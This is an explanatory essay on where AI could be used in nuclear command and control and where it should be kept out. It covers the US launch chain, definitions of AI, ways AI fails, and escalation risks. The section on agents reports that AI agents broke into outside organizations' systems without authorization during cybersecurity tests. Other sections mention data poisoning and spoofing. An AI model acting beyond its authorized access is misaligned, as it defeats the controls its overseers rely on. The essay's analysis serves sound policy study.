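# Which uses of AI in nuclear weapons work are benign, and which should be avoided

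## The question, and how a nuclear launch is decided

Nuclear-armed states depend on computers to build, maintain, guard and command their weapons. Artificial intelligence (AI), which today mostly means software that learns patterns from data, is another way to program computers, so states could use it in almost any part of this work. Some uses would be uncontroversial, but others could help start a nuclear war by mistake.

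*Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025), a November 2025 talk for the scientists' organization Pugwash, gives an example of a harmless use of AI and an example of a bad one, and few people would dispute either. Herbert Lin, who studies security and technology at Stanford University, chose a spell-checker for emails at US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, as the harmless use. His example of a bad use was giving the launch codes to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

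He mainly argues that many uses of AI in nuclear work are either benign or strengthen human control over the weapons, while a narrow set are foolish and potentially catastrophic, and states should never adopt them. He also allows that nobody yet understands some uses well enough to classify them. In an earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), he calls the ChatGPT example a misleading caricature, since no serious proposal would entrust a computer with the decision to launch. Most serious proposals lie somewhere in the middle and are hard to judge.

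The claim is about the AI a state installs in its own systems. Lin's talk sets aside the dangers of an enemy's AI, such as disinformation aimed at leaders. Many uses remain, and sorting them requires knowing what each would feed into. A misspelled email would not affect a weapon, but a wrong entry on a warning display could reach the president within minutes.

### From the first warning to the launch

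Lin writes that in every launch system known to outsiders, a national leader makes the decision and a human chain of command carries the order to the people who launch. No known system has a literal nuclear button. Former officials have described the American chain in some detail. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, reconstructs it from documents and from interviews with General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, and others.

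Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. He may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him, according to the Congressional Research Service, which writes background papers for lawmakers. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but the Service suggests that doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to refusal.

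Much of the planning for a nuclear launch takes place long before a crisis. The president issues guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails, and the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, turn it into more detailed instructions. Military planners then choose targets and match weapons to them, while lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The resulting strike options go into the "black book", which stays near the president at all times. Planners keep the options up to date. If Russia dismantled some of its missile silos, for instance, they would remove those targets.

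The first sign of an adversary's ballistic missile launch is heat from the rocket engines, which infrared sensors on American satellites detect almost at once, Knight-Boyle explains. Ground stations process the data and send them to Strategic Command in Omaha, the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon, and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado. Warning teams at Strategic Command and NORAD then tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. Five ground radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, provide a second, physically different kind of evidence, but they may not detect a long-range missile until about ten minutes after launch.

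According to Kehler, officers then try to confirm what is happening, using any other intelligence they have, and bring in more and more senior people until, if necessary, the president joins the conference. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably call him immediately. His advisers would describe the threat and his options, if he could reach them and chose to listen.

The president could do nothing until the attack had landed, pick an option from the black book, or ask Strategic Command to draw up a new one. Planners can produce a new option relatively quickly if it involves only a few weapons, and lawyers would still review it, at speed. A crisis would not leave enough time to plan a large strike with new objectives.

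A military aide goes everywhere with the president, carrying the "football", a briefcase with the black book and secure communications equipment. To order a strike, the president identifies himself to the command center with a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit". This code confirms his identity but does not unlock any weapon. The Pentagon's command center then composes and broadcasts the Emergency Action Message to the crews. This encrypted order, reportedly about 150 characters long, contains the chosen plan, the time of launch, the codes that unlock the weapons and further codes to authenticate the order. People often use "launch codes" to mean both the president's identification code and the unlock codes, although different people hold them.

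The crews open locked safes and compare the codes in the message with those on their own sealed cards. For missiles in silos, five crews of two officers each oversee a squadron of fifty missiles, and at the set time each crew turns its keys to "vote" for launch. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would launch even if all six officers in the other three crews refused. On a submarine, launch reportedly takes four people, including the captain. Nobody can recall either type of missile after launch.

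According to the Congressional Research Service, missiles from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines close to the American coast in perhaps half that. Detection, assessment and the conference take up part of this time, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and choose. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs of six minutes. The command center could then send the order within a minute of hearing it, and missiles in silos could fire as little as two minutes after the crews receive it. Faster software would save very little time in these later steps, and Lin lists a shorter gap between order and launch among the marginal benefits of AI. Time is scarcest while people work out what the sensors have detected and what to do about it, which is also when a machine's mistake would be hardest to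 catch.

A president could also order a launch when there is no warning of an attack. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and a president could call the command center during a conventional war that was going badly, perhaps. The mechanical steps would be much the same, but no incoming missiles would set a deadline. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he would first have asked his own operations center why the president was calling about nuclear weapons. Officers could ask for more information, call in advisers and slow the process down. Arguments for AI that rest on the shortage of time are therefore much weaker in this case than in a surprise attack.

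### Always and never

Every nuclear command system has to ensure that the weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use and never go off otherwise. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the US National Security Council, describes the requirement in nearly these words in *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk interview about AI in nuclear policy. Specialists use "positive controls" for the measures that ensure the weapons work when ordered and "negative controls" for those that prevent them from going off otherwise.

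Both kinds of demand shape the American chain. Airborne command posts serve "always" because they can take over if an attack destroys the headquarters on the ground. So does the rule that two votes out of five are enough, which prevents the loss or refusal of some crews from stopping a launch. Locks on the weapons, sealed cards and the rule that two people must turn keys together serve "never". The two demands conflict. An extra lock makes an unauthorized launch less likely but gives a proper order one more place to fail, and a backup route for orders has the opposite effect. One can ask of any proposed use of AI which demand it would help meet and whether it would make the other harder to meet. Better face recognition at the door of a weapons store, for example, would mostly serve "never", but it could work against "always" if it locked out the crew when they needed to get in.

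Neither demand covers a launch that is properly authorized but ordered for a bad reason. If a president believed a false alarm and ordered retaliation, the order would pass every check. The codes would match, the crews would turn their keys, and the missiles would work as designed. Knight-Boyle similarly argues that the American system has strong protection against accidental and unauthorized launches, but that only human judgment can prevent one based on miscalculation or misunderstanding.

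### Launching on warning

That danger is greatest under a policy of launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors detect an apparent attack but before any enemy warhead has exploded. The policy exists because an enemy knows where the missile silos are, so a president who waits for certainty could lose the missiles in them. But launching on warning risks responding to an attack that never happened. The United States received false warnings of nuclear attack several times during the Cold War. Radar might confirm or refute a satellite warning, but it detects missiles later than satellites do, so the president might order a launch before the radar evidence arrives.

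Submarines reduce the pressure to launch quickly. They are very hard to find on patrol, so their missiles would probably survive a first strike, and the president could retaliate hours later. Bombers help too, since crews can fly them away from their bases early in a crisis. The submarines' advantage depends on staying hidden, and Lin warns that an adversary with AI and advanced sensors might one day locate them. He also points out that a country without silo missiles would have less to fear from a false warning, because it would have no vulnerable missiles to save. The danger of an error in warning software therefore depends partly on a state's nuclear forces, and is greater for a state that plans to launch within minutes than for one that can absorb a first strike and then retaliate.

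Analysts disagree about how dangerous the current US posture is. William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense, and Tom Collina, in a book that Knight-Boyle cites, argue that US policy drives the president toward launching under attack. Others, whose case the Congressional Research Service also reports, see nothing inherently destabilizing in the option to launch promptly. They reply that the president can always choose to wait, and that he and his advisers would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. That reply has some force, but it depends on the people who receive an ambiguous warning being able to see that it is ambiguous. Software that merged conflicting sensor reports into one confident verdict might resolve the conflict correctly and give the president more time, but it might also hide a disagreement between sensors that should have made him hesitate.

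People do not reliably make up for this by being skeptical. They tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is called automation bias, and a president with a few minutes to decide and no independent source of information would find it hard to resist.

### What is known of present use

Governments disclose very little about where AI is already used in this chain. Lin's mid-2025 article stated that it was not publicly known how any particular country uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command and control, except that staff almost certainly write reports on word processors with predictive text. Vaddi, in the ChinaTalk interview, calls the integration of AI into each country's military a well-kept secret. Somewhat more is publicly known about older automation. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing US early-warning systems as semi-automated,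 with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the data.

The Pentagon does not seem to be putting most of its AI effort into nuclear uses. In June 2026, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp wrote in *War on the Rocks* that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" to other military AI, and that the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They said some nuclear work continued, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

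Commanders want more AI. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that advanced AI would provide "decision advantage", but insisted on keeping a human decision in the loop, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World*. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both the United States and China showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. This is compatible with Scharre and Depp's finding, since a low priority can still grow. But an outsider can't learn from such speeches and signs what each program does or how well it works.

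The Pentagon is replacing many parts of its nuclear command, control and communications network, which creates an obvious opening for AI. By one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the network consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Lin expects AI to be introduced mostly by the managers of individual programs like these, although he thinks much of it calls for policy decisions. How much AI is already in use depends on what counts as AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) describes automation and AI as integral to nuclear operations for decades, which can only be true if the term covers much more than chatbots.

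## What counts as AI

The definition of AI also determines how much software a ban on it would cover. Lin told his Pugwash audience that the difficult issues were hidden in the definitions of "AI" and "the nuclear enterprise".

### Three definitions and six systems

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from an August 1955 proposal asking the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of work at Dartmouth College, as John McCarthy, one of the four researchers who wrote it, recalled on a Stanford University page. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" if people described it precisely enough. The researchers wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans,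 and improve themselves. Lin's 2025 article gives McCarthy's 1955 definition as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines", but the proposal doesn't contain those words. Both wordings describe the aim of a research field, so they don't help much in deciding whether a particular program counts as AI.

A definition that refers to problems reserved for humans also shifts as computers improve. Rapaport's *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"* includes a 1971 remark that AI is a collective name for problems people do not yet know how to solve properly by computer. By that definition, a problem would no longer count as AI once it was solved. Something like this has happened to text recognition, which most people no longer think of as AI even though it uses textbook AI methods.

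The chapter of the U.S. Code on the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) defines AI as a machine-based system that, given objectives set by people, can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Such a system takes in information about its surroundings, turns it into a model by automated analysis, and uses the model to produce options for information or action. The chapter defines machine learning separately, as an application of AI in which systems improve from data or experience without explicit programming. This implies that a system can count as AI without learning. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, adopts the chapter's definition of AI for the Department of Defense.

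The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, revised its definition of AI in 2023. According to the OECD's *What is AI?*, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs may be predictions, recommendations, decisions or, since the revision, content such as text. A system's objectives may be implicit. Systems also differ in how independently they act and whether they keep adapting after people start using them. The OECD counts systems built from rules and knowledge that people write by hand as AI, and accepts that no clear line separates AI from other software.

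Six systems show what these wordings cover. A basic spell-checker compares each word with a stored list and suggests the nearest match. A radar tracking filter works out the path of an aircraft or missile from noisy radar returns. It predicts where the object should be next, compares the prediction with the new return, and corrects itself by a fraction of the difference:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

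In the simplest case, K is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the radar is more precise. A rules-based retaliation system, such as popular accounts describe the Soviet Union's Perimeter to be, would launch missiles once a few conditions written in advance were all true. An image classifier labels photographs, a chatbot answers questions in text, and an AI agent carries out a series of actions through software tools.

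Applying the definitions takes some judgment, especially for systems that do not learn.

| System | 1955 proposal | US statute | OECD | Machine learning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic spell-checker | Unclear | Probably | Probably | No |
| Radar tracking filter | Unclear | Yes | Probably | No |
| Rules-based retaliation system | Unclear | Probably | Probably | No |
| Image classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
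| Chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A tracking filter fits the American statute's definition of AI almost word for word, because it takes in data about the real world, builds a model of an object's motion and makes a prediction. A ban on "AI in nuclear command" that used that definition would cover the kind of software that has tracked missiles and aircraft for decades.

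Limiting the ban to machine learning would avoid that problem but permit the automatic launcher, because people wrote all its rules. Few would want a ban on nuclear AI to allow that. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), a paper for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, counts aircraft autopilots and the control systems of nuclear power plants as rules-based AI. It also cites three specialists, Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, who expected AI in nuclear systems to be rules-based because the consequences of failure are so severe. If the specialists were right, a definition limited to machine learning would exclude much of the AI that states install.

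Other definitions have the same problem. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses one from the philosopher Luciano Floridi that requires a system to learn from data and improve its own behavior. The paper presents this as following the American view, but the American statute has no such requirement, and Floridi's wording would exclude both the filter and the launcher. A US defense act for fiscal year 2019 contains five more definitions, which Stanford Law School has listed. One covers any artificial system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", which would probably include an automatic launcher. Under that definition, whether software counts as AI would also depend on how people supervise it, so the same tracking program could count as AI in one command post but not in another.

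### How each kind works and fails

A rules-based system follows if-then instructions written by people. Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that such a system does the same thing every time it gets the same input. An engineer can also trace which rule produced a result. Within the conditions its designers foresaw, the system can work faster and more consistently than a human operator, but it fails when something happens that they did not foresee. Suppose a retaliation system has the rule "if ground sensors register a massive shock and the link to the capital is dead, launch". An earthquake that cut the link would meet both conditions, and the system would launch unless someone had written an exception for earthquakes. The four researchers at Dartmouth already knew about this weakness. In his part of McCarthy and colleagues' proposal, Nathaniel Rochester wrote that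 one expects a machine to follow its rules "slavishly" and without common sense, and that a programmer whose rules contradict each other can only be annoyed at himself.

Machine learning replaces handwritten rules with numbers that a computer fits to examples. To build a classifier that finds missile launchers in satellite photographs, engineers collect thousands of pictures and label those that contain one. The program starts with more or less arbitrary numbers, called parameters, and classifies the pictures in batches. After each batch, an algorithm changes the parameters slightly in whatever direction would have reduced the errors. After training, the program applies the parameters to new pictures and typically gives each a score, such as 0.93 for "launcher". Machine learning works well where nobody could write down the rules, and with enough data it usually covers many more conditions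 than a rules-based system could.

Machine learning tends to fail on unfamiliar input. A classifier that has only seen launchers on bare ground may miss one under snow, or give a high score to a snow-covered timber truck. The user may not be able to tell from the score that the picture is unlike anything in the training data. An adversary can also cause such errors deliberately. Hruby and Miller describe "spoofing", which is altering an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the label, and "poisoning", which is planting misleading examples in the training data. Nuclear uses have the additional problem that there are almost no examples of real attacks to train on. Messmer adds that people can't necessarily replicate a neural network's decision, which is true of many chatbots because they choose their words partly at random. A finished classifier will normally give the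 same picture the same label, but it is harder to know how it would label a picture that nobody has tried.

A large language model is a machine-learning system first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. It writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic tests judge to be good. A typical failure is a false answer written in the same confident prose as a true one. When summarizing a regulation, a model might also replace a legal term with a near-synonym that has a different legal meaning, and a hurried reader could easily miss the change.

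Wood and colleagues call every output of a language model a fabrication, though many outputs are true because likely words often are. They therefore doubt a claim by Intrafind, which supplies the German armed forces with a search and chat tool, that its chatbot can't fabricate because it works from validated documents. They argue that good documents should reduce errors, but the model still produces a likely continuation, which may not match the documents. They are right to doubt the company's claim, but calling every output a fabrication seems too strong for models that developers also train on problems with checkable answers. Even with these models, good prose is not evidence that an answer is correct. Models used in a back office are also vulnerable to interference. Wood and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 poisoned items in the training data compromised a system.

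An AI agent is usually a language model connected to software tools. A person gives it a goal, and the model picks an action, such as opening a file or running a program. Other software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model stops. No person has to approve each step. A chatbot's mistake normally does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent can act on its own mistakes and do things nobody asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into outside organizations' computer systems without authorization during cybersecurity tests. An agent's instructions therefore don't reliably show what it might do. Restricting which systems it can reach limits it more firmly, provided it can't get around the restrictions.

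Real products often combine several kinds of software. Wood and colleagues describe one example, Palantir's data platform MetaConstellation. Machine-learning programs look for vehicles and buildings in satellite images, users write rules that trigger alerts, and a language interface answers questions in plain English. If the image program misses a vehicle, an alert rule that depends on detecting it won't trigger, even if the rule is sound. An official who knows only that the alert is rules-based therefore doesn't know how it might fail.

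### Lin's claims about machine learning

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin gives several reasons not to expect too much of machine learning. People generally can't understand its internal operations. Because it is statistical, it finds correlations but can't explain causes without other techniques. It can reorganize known facts but can't create new ones. And it is no better than people at dealing with "unknown unknowns", the things nobody has thought to look for. Models have improved a great deal since he published this in mid-2025.

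His claim about opacity has held up best. Hruby and Miller explain that engineers can read every parameter of a neural network but may never learn why training produced those values. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is another output of the same parameters and may not match the computation that produced the answer.

Opacity matters less when someone can check the answer independently, and mathematics is the clearest example. Some AI systems now write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a simple, well-understood program check each step. People can trust a proof that passes without understanding the model, provided the formal statement matches the theorem they care about. A mathematician still has to check a proof written in ordinary prose.

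Such proofs also weaken the argument from statistics. A system trained by statistical methods can produce a proof, which shows why its conclusion must be true, something a correlation can't do. Lin allowed for other techniques, and Lean is one, so the proofs don't strictly contradict him. But they show that the way a system learned doesn't set a simple limit on what it can produce, so "it is only statistics" is a weak reason to reject a proposed use. A better reason to reject using AI to estimate what an enemy leader intends, for example, is that nothing like Lean exists for checking the estimate.

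Whether AI can create new facts depends on what counts as a fact. A new theorem is something nobody knew before. Lin could answer that it was already implicit in the axioms, so the model only reorganized what people knew, but by that standard human mathematicians have never created a fact either. It is much harder to dispute a narrower version of his claim, that no analysis can supply an observation nobody made. If a real attack and a realistic simulation of one produce the same sensor readings, no program that uses only those readings can tell them apart, however sophisticated it is. Lin has this problem in mind when he discusses a training tape that someone mistakenly loaded into an American warning computer in 1979. Recognizing the tape would have taken information from outside the warning system. Either an AI with access to such information or a duty officer with a telephone might have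 recognized it.

Lin's claim that people handle unknown unknowns better than AI is the one most likely to become outdated. The ARC tests are puzzles that require a system to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Language models did very badly on the first of these tests for years, but later models solved most of it, so it would be rash to assume machines will stay worse than people at handling surprises. Still, each puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, whereas a warning of attack may leave out the one fact that would show it to be false.

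Sorting the uses of AI in nuclear work requires only three of Lin's claims: a system can't determine what its inputs leave out, nobody can say in advance exactly when a learned system will fail, and an error may not look like one. The first follows from logic and will apply to any future model. The other two depend on the state of engineering and could change, though better average performance would not be enough to change them. A model that errs once in ten thousand cases instead of once in a hundred is much better, but its users will see fewer errors and may stop checking. Lin also offers what he calls a cynic's view, that AI is what people call something that doesn't quite work, and adds that its faults are often acceptable, as a spell-checker's are.

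### Regulating systems and properties instead of "AI"

Wood and colleagues conclude that nobody should try to regulate "AI" as such. They quote Scharre's comparison of AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which are general technologies with many applications. They argue that criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another, so a rule for the whole class is likely to be unworkable. The systems also fail in different ways, which supports this argument. Testing on unfamiliar pictures makes sense for an image classifier, but it would be irrelevant to a list of if-then rules and would not show what an agent might do with a password.

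A wide term like "AI" lets a president promise in one sentence that humans, not AI, will decide on nuclear use, and be roughly understood. A list of banned techniques would be harder to explain and would quickly go out of date. But the engineers who buy and test the equipment need to know which software the promise covers, and so would the other party to a treaty. Lin lists disagreement about what counts as AI among the reasons international agreements are unlikely, and calls the Russian and Western views "very different". His slides do not explain the difference or cite a Russian source for it, so it is hard to judge how much it would matter in a negotiation.

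Wood and colleagues want people to say "large language models" or "computer vision systems" instead. These terms are more precise, but a rule limited to them would still not cover the rules-based launcher. They also acknowledge that the context of use usually matters more than the system when judging whether a use is permissible. It therefore seems better to base the most important rules on what software does. The 2026 military AI bill does this when it defines an autonomous weapon separately from AI, as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator, whatever kind of program controls it. Congress took a partly similar approach to nuclear weapons in its defense act for fiscal year 2025. The act still referred to AI, but according to the summary in AGORA's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*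 entry, it named particular things that AI must not compromise, such as the validation of command communications.

A rule that no software may issue a launch order without a deliberate human act would cover handwritten rules, neural networks and agents, but would not restrict tracking filters. Negotiators could write it without agreeing on what intelligence is, though they would have to define "deliberate act."

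Properties of the software can justify further rules, such as whether a system keeps changing after its operators have tested it. The OECD warns that later adaptation can invalidate earlier safety assurances, and that vouching for every future version of a system is much harder than vouching for a fixed one. A nuclear command could reasonably allow an image classifier that its engineers retrain and retest every year, but forbid one that adjusts itself while in use.

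## What counts as the nuclear enterprise

A rule about software in nuclear command also has to define what nuclear command includes. A warship's tracking program, a telephone exchange and a satellite photograph of an airfield can all affect a nuclear decision, although none of them is part of a nuclear weapon. A definition limited to the weapons and the order to fire them leaves such things out, while a broad definition may cover most of a state's armed forces.

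### The parts of the enterprise

Lin starts his description of the nuclear enterprise with the stockpile program, which designs, produces and certifies new warheads and maintains existing ones. Delivery vehicles, including ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and gravity bombs dropped from aircraft, carry the warheads to their targets. Platforms, such as silos, submarines and aircraft, hold the vehicles until launch. The command system connects all of these to the national leader.

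American specialists use two abbreviations for the command system. NC2, nuclear command and control, is the exercise of authority over nuclear operations, which in the United States comes from the president. NC3, nuclear command, control and communications, consists of the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people used to exercise that authority. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, calls NC2 the "ways" and NC3 the "means" in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). When a president orders a strike, the order is an exercise of NC2, while the briefcase, the telephone line and the officer who answers belong to NC3. A program that drafted advice for the president would affect how he used his authority, while one that rerouted his call around a broken cable would affect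 only NC3.

In May 2025 the Congressional Research Service cited an estimate of 204 NC3 systems, but by August it was citing 250. The Pentagon is unlikely to have added 46 systems in three months, so the estimates probably count different things. Shanahan writes that the US Air Force alone owns over 100 separate NC3 systems.

The boundaries of NC3 are also unclear. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count the missiles, submarines and bombers themselves as a subsystem of NC3, alongside sensors, command posts and communications, so a bomber is both a platform and part of the command system. NC3 also relies partly on civilian infrastructure, including ordinary phone lines, undersea cables and commercial satellites, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter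 of an official handbook from 2020. A telephone company that used AI to route calls might therefore already be handling NC3 traffic.

Official uses of the word "enterprise" differ too. The U.S. Air Force (2017) policy directive for its "Nuclear Enterprise" applies to people, including contractors, who operate, maintain, secure, inspect or account for nuclear equipment. The British government uses "Defence Nuclear Enterprise" to mean the network of public bodies and companies that build, maintain and operate the country's nuclear deterrent. Britain now keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so shipyards and reactor makers are a large part of this network. The network's work also includes attack submarines, which have nuclear reactors but carry no nuclear weapons. Software for scheduling the construction of an attack submarine would therefore be part of the British enterprise, although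 it has almost nothing to do with whether anyone uses a nuclear weapon.

### The five functions

American doctrine divides the work of nuclear command into five functions. The definitions below follow Shanahan and Lin, and the everyday tasks are illustrations.

| Function | What it covers | An everyday task |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces | Booking a missile crew's next training session |
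| Planning | Writing and revising plans for the use of nuclear weapons | Updating the estimated chance that a weapon would destroy its target |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and world events | Checking new satellite images of a foreign missile base |
| Decision-making | Assessing, reviewing and consulting about the use or movement of nuclear weapons | Reviewing a request to move a weapon between bases |
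| Force direction | Preparing, sending and authenticating orders to launch, stop or disable weapons | Sending a practice message for crews to authenticate |

Force management, planning and situation monitoring go on every day. Lin treats decision-making and force direction as episodic, although crews practice for them constantly.

The planning task involves a short calculation. In the Department of Defense's handbook, planners estimate the chance that a weapon will do the required damage, which they call damage expectancy, by multiplying four probabilities:

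damage expectancy = reliability × prelaunch survivability × chance of penetrating defenses × chance of damage on arrival

Prelaunch survivability is the chance that the weapon survives an enemy strike before it is launched. If each of the four figures were 0.9, their product would be about 0.66. AI could help estimate any of them, and an error in one would change the product by the same percentage.

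Cortino and Murphy warn that the functions will blur together in a crisis, as leaders try to reconcile conflicting information with little time. An image program that normally helps analysts watch a missile base might, within an hour, be supplying new coordinates to planners and evidence to the president's advisers. An official who approved the program for monitoring could not assume it would be used only for that.

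The functions also don't settle every question of scope. Lin includes nuclear surety, the protection of weapons against accident, theft and unauthorized use, in force management. The Department of Defense lists weapons safety and security separately from NC3, as the other half of a larger Nuclear Command and Control System. A ban on AI in NC3 might therefore cover a facial recognition camera at the door of a weapons store under Lin's division but not under the Department's.

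### Where to draw the line

The narrowest definition of the nuclear enterprise includes only the launch decision, meaning a leader's choice to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping used roughly this definition in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control the decision. Christopher Ford, who was a senior arms control official in the first Trump administration, calls their statement "low-hanging fruit" in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026), because national leaders are unlikely to want to hand that decision to a machine.

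A broader boundary contains all of NC2 and NC3. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (2007) provides a usable version, which covers the systems that send out launch orders and the systems that commanders use for any of the five functions. A warning satellite and a crew-training schedule would fall inside, but a warhead laboratory would not, even though it is part of the nuclear enterprise. Leaving it out may do little harm, because how close software is to a weapon is a poor guide to how much it could affect the decision to fire one. Shanahan expects AI to be very useful in warhead design and weapon safety, with minimal risk in many such uses.

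The widest definition includes everything that feeds into the command system or could disrupt it. Shanahan wants leaders to examine AI throughout this area, including in conventional weapons, sensors, intelligence systems and computer networks. An opponent's command system is relevant too, because a state can start a nuclear war by frightening the other side into launching.

The choice of boundary also affects answers to factual questions. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal NC2 procedures. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), an issue brief from an American advocacy group, had already said that China, Russia and the United States were installing AI-powered analysis and decision-support systems in their nuclear command networks. They can't both be right if they mean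 the same thing by AI and by the command network. They may disagree partly because they count different amounts of the surrounding software, but secrecy prevents outsiders from settling the question.

### An interceptor launch that looks like an attack on satellites

Aegis is a combat system that US Navy ships use to track and shoot down aircraft and missiles. It is highly automated, and Lin notes that its maker, Lockheed Martin, is adding AI to it. In February 2008, an Aegis ship destroyed a satellite with an SM-3, an interceptor built for missile defense. Engineers changed the software and added instruments but did not modify the missile. Lin imagines a scenario in which a Chinese early-warning satellite detects an AI-driven SM-3 launch and China takes it for an attack on a satellite.

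Software on the ship might recommend firing at an incoming missile, and the crew might agree. The Chinese satellite would detect heat from the interceptor's engine, but that heat doesn't show the interceptor's target. Chinese officers know that this kind of interceptor has destroyed a satellite before. If they concluded that the United States had started to destroy the satellites that warn China of an attack, they might expect a nuclear strike and prepare their own missiles for launch. This could happen even if the software was right about the incoming missile. The software has no part in the decision to launch nuclear weapons or in American NC2 and NC3, so only the widest boundary would include it.

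This example is open to doubt. The Navy's target in 2008 was only about 250 kilometers up, while American missile-warning satellites are in geosynchronous orbit, at about 36,000 kilometers. If China's are similarly high, its officers would have little reason to think an SM-3 could reach them, though they might fear for lower satellites with other military uses. A crew could also fire the same interceptor without any AI, and China could misread that launch just as easily. AI would add to the danger if it made such launches faster or more frequent, or if it replaced an officer who would have considered how China might interpret the launch.

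Lin describes a more direct route in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. A state might authorize AI to make non-nuclear attacks on satellites that guide an opponent's conventional weapons. If those satellites also served the opponent's nuclear forces, the opponent would lose part of its nuclear command system, so the danger wouldn't depend on it misreading the attack.

The same thing could happen on the ground. Many command posts and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces, an overlap specialists call entanglement. The Arms Control Association describes how bad code or incomplete data could lead planning software to give too little weight to this overlap and propose a strike on an enemy's nuclear command facilities. Ford thinks such a strike could be a problem even if the software worked as designed. A military would train it to win the conventional battle,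 and destroying a headquarters might be an excellent way to do that. But the enemy's leaders might fear losing control of their nuclear weapons and use them first.

Ford doubts that anyone could train AI to win battles while controlling escalation. He regards conventional battle as a largely mechanical problem, whereas controlling escalation depends on the fears and values of the opposing leaders. He therefore expects greater nuclear danger from AI in conventional war than from AI within nuclear command. He says this judgment needs further study, including simulations.

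### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI could help an enemy find submarines that carry nuclear missiles, or mobile missile launchers on land, by combining many weak clues. A single underwater microphone may pick up a faint sound that could come from a submarine or from something else. A program that compared that sound with readings from drones and other microphones over several days might pick out a submarine's track.

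The Arms Control Association reports that some analysts have speculated about placing swarms of underwater drones in the passages that submarines use. It expects mobile missiles on land to become vulnerable before submarines do, because finding submarines would require ocean sensors that are still immature. Finding a launcher on land takes constant surveillance and an understanding of its crew's routines. Swarms of reconnaissance drones could help with both if algorithms combined their observations with satellite, radar and electronic data. These are forecasts, and Ford recalls that American forces found it extremely difficult to locate Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in 1991.

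It is also unclear which countries would lose most. The United States, Britain and France hide their missile submarines in the open ocean. Russia and China keep theirs in protected waters near home, where an enemy would have a smaller area to search. They also rely far more than the United States on mobile land missiles. Ford therefore sees no obvious winner. He adds that finding a submarine is much less destabilizing if the attacker can't also sink it quickly and reliably.

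The planning formula shows why a government would worry anyway. If all four factors were 0.9, its missiles would have a damage expectancy of about 0.66. If an opponent's tracking then cut their prelaunch survivability to 0.3, damage expectancy would fall to about 0.22, even though the missiles and warheads had not changed. The government might respond by adding warheads to missiles that it could launch on warning, and in a crisis it might be tempted to fire first.

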